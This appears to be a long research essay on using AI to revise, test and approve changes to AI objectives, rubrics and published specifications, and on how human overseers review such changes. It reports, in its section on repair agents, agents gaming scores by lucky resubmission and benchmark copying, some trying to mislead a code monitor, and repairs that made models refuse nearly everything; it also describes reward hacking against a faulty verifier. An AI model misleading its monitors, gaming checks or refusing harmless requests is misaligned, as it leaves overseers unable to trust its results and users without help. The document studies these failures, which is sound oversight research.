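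Rezaei and colleagues also show why missing criteria matter. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in each training step is then at most a constant times $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$, the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria weigh 6 in total, adding one that weighs 4 cuts this limit by two thirds. This assumes that the new criteria describe things people want, since a spurious criterion adds error of its own.

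The experimenters trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with several kinds of rubric. The first column below shows its score on held-out questions, which they graded using only rubric items written by people. The second shows the share of comparisons it won on AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow general instructions.

| Source of the rubric | Score on human-written items | AlpacaEval wins |
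|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0% |
| A model, before training | 58.8 | 39.5% |
| People, before training | 61.0 | 46.4% |
| People, plus items a model drew from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% |
| People, plus items a model drew from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0% |

Rubrics written by people beat those a model wrote from scratch, and a model's revisions improved the human rubrics further. The gain on human-written items is modest, but it matters because the drafting model had no influence over those items. A model may be better at editing rubrics than at writing them, although the drafting model here was o3-mini, now an old model.

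The drafter's instructions allow it to introduce only criteria based on one of the two responses. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but it also means that the drafter, like the pairwise searches described earlier, would miss an attribute such as community well-being.

Yang and colleagues use AI agents to find and fix flaws in a rubric before training reveals them. One agent writes a response that meets every item in the rubric but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another agent amends the rubric, and a reviewer checks that the response now loses marks and that the other valid items remain. The agents also keep a record of earlier attacks so that new repairs do not undo old ones. The resulting rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass. When the agents worked without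 writing responses, the figure was only 71.7%, so a concrete bad answer seems to help a drafter much more than being told to look for loopholes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled all four roles, so a defect it does not recognize could go undetected at every step.

Other methods differ mainly in when they revise. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts revising when the reward stays saturated, which means the rubric no longer separates good responses from bad. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the drafter alongside the model so the rubric can change at every step. Revisions then come minutes apart or less, which leaves people no realistic chance to approve each one.

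*RARE* (2026) replaces saturated rubric items with checks on the differences that remain. This keeps the rubric useful for training, but it could also leave some attributes neglected. A model may meet an item every time because it has been rewarded for doing so. Once the item is removed, further training could weaken that quality unless a new item covers it. A safer approach would be to keep the old item at a low weight, or to keep measuring it without rewarding it.

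Fan and Yoon also warn that if a drafter bases its amendments on the model's own responses, the rubric can drift toward whatever the model already does. They therefore let the drafter clarify an item's wording but not change what it requires, and they accept a revision only if it also improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases. For example, a drafter may change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" because the item was always meant to require asking. This restriction guards against drift, but it also prevents the drafter from adding an attribute that the first rubric left out.

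Rewording a rubric item does not help if the judge model does not apply it. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses, deleted the content that a rubric item required, and had judge models score them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. During training with these judges, the reward rose while responses met the rubric less and less, according to a panel of stronger models. An overseer who sees high scores after an amendment should check some of the responses before concluding that the amendment worked.

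### Changing a published specification

Much less is public about how companies use models to draft changes to documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) describes these rules as "essentially frozen between releases", though public backlash sometimes prompts a quick rewrite. The paper proposes that each company set up an internal court of five to seven full-time staff. Users would flag responses that seem to break the rules, an AI system would sort the flags, and the court would choose a few cases, invite public comments, and publish reasoned decisions. These decisions would serve as training examples, and models could also consult them while working. The court would thus develop the rules by interpreting them, without anyone redrafting the whole document.

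The court would make the final choice of cases, but only from those the AI system forwarded to it. Darmon and Reed suggest that the system could start by requiring a minimum number of users to flag the same issue. The medicine cases might never reach the court, because the people affected did not think anything had gone wrong.

People outside the companies can already propose amendments. *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)*, a post aimed at AI safety researchers, recommends drafting a passage, explaining why it would help, getting feedback from experienced colleagues and sending it to someone at the company who works on the document. The company can add the passage in a moment, although training a model on the new version is expensive. Claude's constitution thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including a bishop and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author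 of the rule-refinement study above. One reader of the post objected that outsiders can't test their drafts and get no feedback until the next public release. This seems to be the main weakness of outside drafts, but it is less serious when the company has not considered the subject, because even an imperfect draft brings it to the company's attention.

### Common faults in drafts

A draft may fix the example that prompted it but not other cases of the same kind. For example, the simpler of He and colleagues' two methods turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into one that requires each response to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Presumably one of the three conversations the drafting model was given involved a song. Its instructions explicitly required the revised rule to be generally applicable. All five of this method's revisions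 failed the check on meaning, although the drafting model was small and a current one would probably do better.

This fault would be harder to spot in a capable model's draft. For the medicine cases, the model might write "do not suggest that low-salt meals can replace blood pressure tablets". That rule covers the complaints in the file, but it would not cover a later case in which a user stops taking insulin.

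Specific wording sometimes works better than general wording. Rezaei and colleagues also tried adding the same broad requirements to every rubric, and the items drawn from pairs of responses did better on all nine measures. A judge can apply "puts Paris in Europe" much more reliably than "contains no errors". A sensible compromise is to state the general rule in the specification and attach specific items to it for scoring, so that anyone can see which cases the items leave out.

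A new rule added to a list of 56 could also conflict with any of them, and an author who reads only the draft will not notice. He et al. revised one rule at a time. They told the drafting model to consider interactions with other rules but did not show it any. In a rubric, a conflict may be hidden because the reward is the sum of the item scores. If one item gives five points for supporting every claim with evidence and another deducts three for listing too much, a model that lists everything still gains two points. The weights then determine which item prevails, even though nobody has discussed which one should.

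Drafts also tend toward requirements that are easy to check. One of the rules told models to respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights and rights of association. One revision banned names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers, and then repeated the original list. A judge can find a phone number in seconds, so in practice judges would probably rely mostly on the first half. Another revision banned disclosing any personal information and dropped the right of association. Read literally, that ban would stop a chatbot from putting the user's own address on a letter. An overseer can catch a dropped item by comparing the old and new texts, but has to think of real cases to see that a ban is too broad.

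### When the assistant supplies the options

Whoever writes the only draft has a lot of control over the result, even if somebody else makes the decision. Take the recommender in week 6, when its total value is 18 and its objective is still revenue alone. Suppose the assistant proposes adding engagement. The total value would end at 10 under the current objective and 14.1 under the amended one, so an overseer who compares the two will approve the draft. But an objective that also included well-being would end at 17.3, and switching the optimizer off would keep the value at 18. The overseer therefore loses almost four points despite choosing the better of the two options. The assistant may have omitted well-being by mistake, without trying to steer anyone.

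Asking for more drafts helps less than you might expect. The simpler method from He and colleagues compared ten drafts in every round and still chose the one about a song. All ten came from the same model and the same three conversations, and the method picked the winner by a single number. Under these conditions, a longer list can make the result worse. Suppose one draft in 50 has a flaw that happens to raise its score. A list of ten drafts has an 18% chance of including at least one such draft, a list of a hundred has an 87% chance, and the flawed draft will tend to win.

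It helps to compare drafts by what they would reward instead of how they read. The method in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) generates pairs of responses to compare competing rubrics, and also discourages unnecessary items. The paper reports better results in later training than other methods of revising rubrics. However, a language model makes the comparison, and it may misjudge responses it cannot verify, such as complex code.

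None of these experiments tested whether people choose better when they see several drafts. A reasonable design would take drafts from different models and at least one person, and always include the options of changing nothing and stopping the system. The assistant would then show the overseer cases where applying the drafts leads to different verdicts. For the two versions of the torture rule, one such case is when a user praises slavery and the AI changes the subject. An overseer can decide in a minute whether that response is acceptable, and the answer determines which version to use. This method only reveals differences between the drafts, so if all of them leave out well-being, the overseer has to get that option from somewhere else.

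## Testing a proposed repair

Suppose the overseer likes a draft rule for the medicine cases that forbids the chatbot from suggesting that food can replace a prescribed drug. Even though the wording looks right, nobody can tell from it how a model trained on the rule will behave. The model might follow the rule for blood pressure tablets but not for insulin, or start referring every question about salt to a doctor. Similarly, the user ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward looked sensible until the flattery problem appeared.

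A trial can reveal such problems before they reach users. Someone trains a copy of the model under the amended objective, then compares it with the current model on the failure and on anything else that should not get worse. If the repair doesn't work, they change it and try again. People do this slowly because each attempt requires new code, a training run and a careful look at the results, but AI agents can now do much of this work.

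### Agents that try hundreds of repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten well-known failures in small open models. The agents changed the models' training, including the data and the mathematical function that training minimizes, rather than redrafting written rules.

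For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. On each benchmark $b$, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the repair closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a repair closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. A repair that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero overall.

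A run went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature and wrote up earlier methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before training, so that it could not invent a justification after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
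4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the new model and posted the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. It disqualified any model that did significantly worse than the original on general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

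| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Changes its text with a person's demographic group | 60% |
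| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores could be misleading because they come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. A held-out measure is a test that neither the system in training nor the assistant has seen or been selected on. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark in an account that the agents could not read. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

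The researchers then ran open-ended audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario, talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and rated its worst behaviour. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For these later tests, they used whichever leading method had the best held-out score. Because that choice relied on the held-out benchmark, the benchmark no longer gave an unbiased estimate of the method's performance, so they treat the audits as the final test.

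### How much faster than people?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison was not fair, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers could not see how their proposals scored and revise them, while the agents could learn from every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

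The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The held-out improvements do not have this problem, which makes them more convincing than the comparison with people.

The number of trials is the more important result, because no researcher could write, train and score 150 methods in two days. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. In the earlier 60-day example, AI help with noticing, diagnosing and drafting cut the revision interval to 19.5 days, including 10 days of testing and retraining. If testing takes half of those 10 days and agents make it ten times faster, the interval falls to 15 days.

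An overseer in a hurry could probably stop a run early, since scores reached on average about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. A method from the middle of the leaderboard also did about as well as the winning method in audits, where lower scores are better. For deception, the original model scored 7.5, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

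Some evidence suggests that the approach works on much larger models. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety scores, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for scores on the same audit that produced these figures, and the result covers only the same ten failures.

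### Repairs that only looked good

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, they usually found a repair that worked only on that benchmark. For prompt injection, one team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. Of two other benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. But it closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. An overseer who ran only the held-out test would have approved the repair, so one held-out measure may not be enough.

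Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three teams improved their results on their own benchmark, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference to results on benchmarks they had not been optimized for.

The agents also found many repairs that kept a model from helping with harmful requests by making it refuse nearly everything. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the researchers' check for excessive refusals rejected it. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 failed the refusal check. Without that check, the search would have picked a model that scored higher on safety but was less useful to people with harmless questions.

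The checks on general ability were less sensitive. Scores for following precise instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every winning method still passed. With only 200 test prompts, the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. It could rule out a collapse but not a 10-point loss, which a company might well object to in a real product.

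An automated review of the 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents cheated in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became a reported method. The true number is probably higher, since the review may have missed some. The researchers also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future agents might try harder.

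### People chose what to measure

People did a lot of the work before the agents started. They chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the right thing. The 6.4 hours do not include this work.

They also required each held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on, but in new scenarios or another format. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as different mechanisms, for example, so the held-out test for the first does not show whether a repair also prevents the second.

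Chen and colleagues show that agents can speed up the repair of known failures, but not that agents can discover a neglected attribute. For example, the agents repeatedly produced excessive refusal, and only a check that people had installed in advance kept it out of the results.

For the medicine cases, someone would first have to turn 40 conversations into a test. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that generates a realistic evaluation from a few examples of a new failure. Such a tool could save a lot of time, but someone would still have to notice the first examples.

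### Auditing a faulty checker

A trial can also fail because the program that marks the answers is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this in a form of reinforcement learning in which a program, the verifier, rewards every answer that passes its check. They asked a small language model to replace the digits in a string according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every replacement was right, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and errors before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

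As training went on, the reward rose and correctness fell. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably detect such errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, reward and update. The same verifier could be used in two situations, one where every answer it accepts is correct and another where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any monitor that reads only this record must give the same result in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power doesn't change this, but a monitor given the rules of the task can check the other digits itself.

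Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to correct the training. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts every correct answer in this setting, so the probability of acceptance is $p = p_G + p_H$. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, which is the gradient $g_R = \nabla p$. The correction has four steps:

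1. Pick accepted answers at random and find out whether each is really correct.
2. Use the wrong ones to estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction in which accepted errors grow fastest. If the audit covers a quarter of the accepted answers, each error counts four times to make up for those nobody checked.
3. Remove the part of this direction that lies along $g_R$. The remainder, $P_\perp \nabla p_H$, has no immediate effect on how often the verifier accepts answers.
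4. Train in the direction $g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Step 3 matters because correct and incorrect answers depend on the same parameters, so pushing against the errors directly can make correct answers rarer too. This happened at first in one of the paper's simpler experiments. After step 3, the correction leaves the growth of $p$ unchanged, so if it lowers $p_H$, it must raise $p_G$ by the same amount.

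In an example model with two parameters, $\nabla p_H = (1.2, 1)$ and $\nabla p_G = (-0.2, -1)$, so $g_R = (1, 0)$. Under ordinary training, accepted errors grow at a rate of 1.2 and correct answers shrink at a rate of 0.2. Step 3 leaves $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, training moves in the direction $(1, -2)$, so accepted errors shrink at a rate of 0.8 and correct answers grow at a rate of 1.8. Acceptance grows at a rate of 1 in both cases.

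In the digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

This is an impressive result for partial checking, but the audits were always right. That is easy to arrange with digits and much harder with advice about medicines. Sparse audits also give noisier estimates of the direction in step 2. If training produced a million accepted answers, a person auditing a quarter of them at one minute each would need about two working years. AI systems would therefore have to do most of the auditing, and their labels would contain errors.

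Finding out that the verifier is faulty takes far less work than correcting the training. A person who checked ten of the accepted answers at the end of the uncorrected run would probably have found all ten wrong.

### When a short trial picks the wrong reward

A trial shows how well an objective works for a model at one stage of training, and the result can change later. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with reward functions for simulated robots, including some written by language models. The method copies a robot's partly trained controller once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly with its reward, and compares the copies on the same measure of task success. No reward has an advantage because its copy started out better or because it gives higher scores.

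In the main task, a robot arm has to open a cabinet. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for partial progress. A reward closer to the real task won consistently only later. The robot had to reach a certain level of skill before the comparison meant much.

Training on the task reward from the start gave a peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022. Starting with the partial-progress reward and then switching to the task reward gave a peak of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163. When Wu and colleagues gave the first approach extra training to match the training used in the comparisons, its peak rose to 0.339 but its final score was still 0.019, so an overseer who looked only at the peaks would have missed most of the difference between the two approaches.

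The researchers chose whether and when to switch using one set of random starting conditions, then tested that choice on others. The procedure recommended switching for one set of model-written rewards but not for another. When the comparisons are ambiguous, it keeps the current objective. That is reasonable for a robot in a simulator, but if a system's current objective is already doing harm, its overseer may prefer to shut it down.

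The evidence is narrow because the main experiments compare three rewards at a time, and every method failed on a cube-stacking task, leaving nothing to rank. A three-week trial of the recommender's revenue objective would also give limited evidence. It would look like a success because the decline begins after week 4. A short trial can justify using an objective only for a short time, after which the overseer needs to test it again.

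### A minimal test of an amendment

For the rule about prescribed medicines, a minimal test would contain the following:

1. **Pass marks set in advance.** The overseer writes down how much the failure must fall and how much loss elsewhere is acceptable. After seeing a good result, people find it easy to excuse a side effect.
2. **A fair comparison.** One copy of the model trains under the amended objective and another under the current one, from the same starting point and for the same time. Otherwise, an improvement may come from the extra training.
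3. **Several tests of the failure.** These include the 40 original cases, new cases about insulin and other drugs, and longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing.
4. **Tests for side effects.** The model should still give ordinary advice about food, and should not refuse harmless questions or lose general ability. To detect a drop half as large as the agents' 200-prompt check could, a test needs about 800 prompts.
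5. **Held-out measures.** Someone other than the drafter keeps at least two tests that neither the drafter nor the assistant has seen. If a result leads to a new draft, that draft needs a fresh test.
6. **A human audit.** People check a random sample of the answers that the automatic grader accepted. If 300 are all correct, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong.
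7. **A count of attempts.** The overseer should know whether the amendment was the only one tried or the best of 150, and should see the finalist's results from several new training runs.

Agents can run most of this testing within days for a small model, though repeated training runs of a large one could take much longer. The tests will not reveal a harm that takes months to develop. The company could release the amended model to a small share of users first, keep the old version ready to restore, and repeat the tests at intervals as the model and its users change.

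## How people approve revisions prepared by AI

Suppose the rule about prescribed medicines has passed its tests. The overseer now receives the draft, the test results and the assistant's recommendation to approve. The overseer could approve a bad amendment or reject a good one, and hurrying makes both mistakes more likely.

Let $b$ be the share of drafts that are bad, $c$ the share of bad drafts that the overseer catches, and $r$ the share of good drafts that the overseer wrongly rejects. The share of approved amendments that are bad is then

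$$\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-r)}$$

Suppose 10% of drafted amendments are bad and the overseer rejects 10% of the good ones. If a careful overseer catches 80% of the bad amendments, 2.4% of the approved amendments are bad. If a hurried overseer catches only 20%, 9.0% are bad.

In the earlier example, a revision took 60 days, including five for approval. If each bad amendment requires another 60-day cycle, the hurried overseer's extra mistakes add about four days per approved amendment, which cancels the time saved by cutting approval to one day. Once AI has shortened the cycle to 19.5 days, the same mistakes add only 1.3 days, so hurrying looks better. But this comparison counts only time, and a bad amendment can also do damage that the next revision cannot undo.

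The evidence on how often people make these mistakes comes from studies, described below, in which people checked facts, answered exam questions, rated a research paper, oversaw the grading of tests and reviewed code. Nobody in them approved a change to an AI system's objective, so the results are only a rough guide. Approving an amendment also differs from checking a fact because the right amendment depends on what people want.

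Approval may benefit less from AI help than drafting does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. By that measure, the teams tended to do better when creating content but worse when making decisions. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to newer systems.

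### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

The researchers also trained an AI checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

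| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, except that people decide when its confidence is low | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI selected | 91.3% |

People could improve on the AI because its confidence indicated where it was more likely to be wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

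People judge only about one sentence in seven under this arrangement, which saves them a lot of time but limits the errors they can catch. The combined system was 91.3% accurate and still made about 167 errors, roughly 125 of them in sentences where the AI was confident and nobody checked. An overseer who reads only the amendments that an assistant is unsure about would have the same problem, and should also read a random sample of the others.

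### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people rating the 280 uncertain sentences. They gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of the AI checker's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
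| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy on these sentences.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people relied on it too much and did much worse than they would have alone. This over-reliance occurred even though raters saw several on-screen warnings that the AI could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy did not reduce it. A verdict shown with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, while the effect of a bare verdict was not statistically significant.

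The quotations alone did no significant harm, probably because an AI checker can find useful evidence even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a sentence gives 1951 as the year a treaty took effect, and the AI quotes a page that gives 1952 but still rates the sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation has to compare the dates and will probably notice the error, but may not compare them if the AI also provides a fluent explanation and a favourable verdict.

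On these figures, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing the evidence alone only if the AI were right in more than about 74% of the cases people see. That is unlikely if people see mainly cases that are difficult for the AI. Nobody knows how often the AI would be right in the cases people see when the task is reviewing amendments.

Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This did not lead to over-reliance, but it did not help either. The text was twice as long as in any other version, and the raters may have ignored it.

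The benefit of evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence made no significant difference. The most leading version of the assistance, which added reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. People who had taken part before could join the round that produced the 91.3% result, so practice may explain some of that gain. When practised raters worked without AI output, the combined system reached 90.3%. Someone who approves amendments every week is more like a practised rater than a new one, so they may gain little from an assistant's evidence.

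Every form of assistance increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and showing them only search results slowed them the most. All of the time saved came from giving people fewer sentences to judge.

### Guidance from the model under review

An assistant might also suggest what the overseer should check. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, a participant estimated the probability of each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Half of them also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two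 words the answer depended on.

The guidance did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74% correctly. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so someone who accepted all its answers would have scored slightly higher than either group's average. Ten other people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

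Part of the problem was the quality of the guidance, as experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to be useful. But whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, they found at least one question that could have led a participant towards the right answer. A newer model would probably write better questions, but it might also make more convincing mistakes.

More worryingly, doing research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one, even though the mistake was elsewhere.

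The same thing could easily happen with the medicine rule. An overseer might confirm that the 40 complaints are real, that the draft forbids what the chatbot did, and that the new model passed its tests. The overseer could be reassured by these checks without learning that the tests never mentioned insulin.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. In it, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The two groups had similar accuracy overall, but those who had read both arguments did better when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the opposing outputs in the DeepMind experiment did not help. Asking an assistant for the best case against its own draft takes little effort and is worth trying, but an overseer should not rely on it.

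There is reason to be more optimistic about amendments. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the people probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more facts, but it may last longer for amendments because, as Jain and colleagues argue, people are by definition the authority on their own preferences. An overseer may know less than an assistant about blood pressure and still know better how cautious users want the chatbot to be. That knowledge only helps if the overseer thinks about the question before adopting the assistant's answer.

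### Several reviewers with one critique

A company could ask several people to approve an amendment. In the DeepMind experiment, combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. This works because people make different mistakes, but they are less likely to do so if they all start from the same AI-written analysis.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde et al., 2026) describes a small trial that illustrates the risk. The trial used one paper that an AI conference had rejected after its four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people received one detailed critique written by ChatGPT and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On the conference's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it.

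The critique listed many strengths and weaknesses, and may have anchored all four people near the middle of the scale. Anchoring is when a first piece of information pulls later judgments towards it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it. With one paper and four people in each group, the narrower range could also be due to chance or to differences between the groups. All four people found the task easier than an ordinary review, and only two of them opened the paper.

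If the effect is real, agreement among reviewers will be misleading. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of bad amendments and any one of them can block a draft. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 94%. If they all rely on the same critique and miss the same flaws, they still catch only 60%, so approval by all three is no more reliable than approval by one. It would be safer for at least one reviewer to work from the original complaints and the draft, without the assistant's analysis.

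### More drafts than people can review

AI can produce amendments much faster than people can read them. The online rubric method described earlier adds about eight items per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, a person who spent one minute on each item would need 133 hours to approve them all.

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 changes that staff proposed at the start, this works out as follows:

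| | Early 2025 | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84% and partly replaced human review. Approvals without comment roughly doubled and account for most of the reviewers' extra work.

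Reviewers still paid attention to AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took 22% longer to complete, although they were also considerably larger. Approving a simple change without comment may be reasonable. The figures show that the company kept up by letting work skip human review, since the reviewers did not get faster.

It is unclear whether people treat AI-written code more leniently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

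AI reviewers do not seem to have solved the capacity problem. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but they worried about relying on it too much. Those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Perhaps the developers with the most to review were the most likely to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit.

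An overseer can calculate in advance how many drafts reviewers have time to read. Five reviewers with ten hours a week each can spend half an hour on each of 100 drafts. If AI raises the number of drafts from 80 a week to 240, the company has to cut the time per draft to 12.5 minutes, leave 140 drafts unread or let a queue build up. It could also ask the assistant to combine or discard drafts before anyone reads them, which would be better than skimming, provided someone sometimes checks the discarded ones.

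People may also use their limited time badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer, which was impossible in the time and removed the benefit of using AI. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards, participants suggested focusing on the cases that mattered most, such as students who had narrowly failed.

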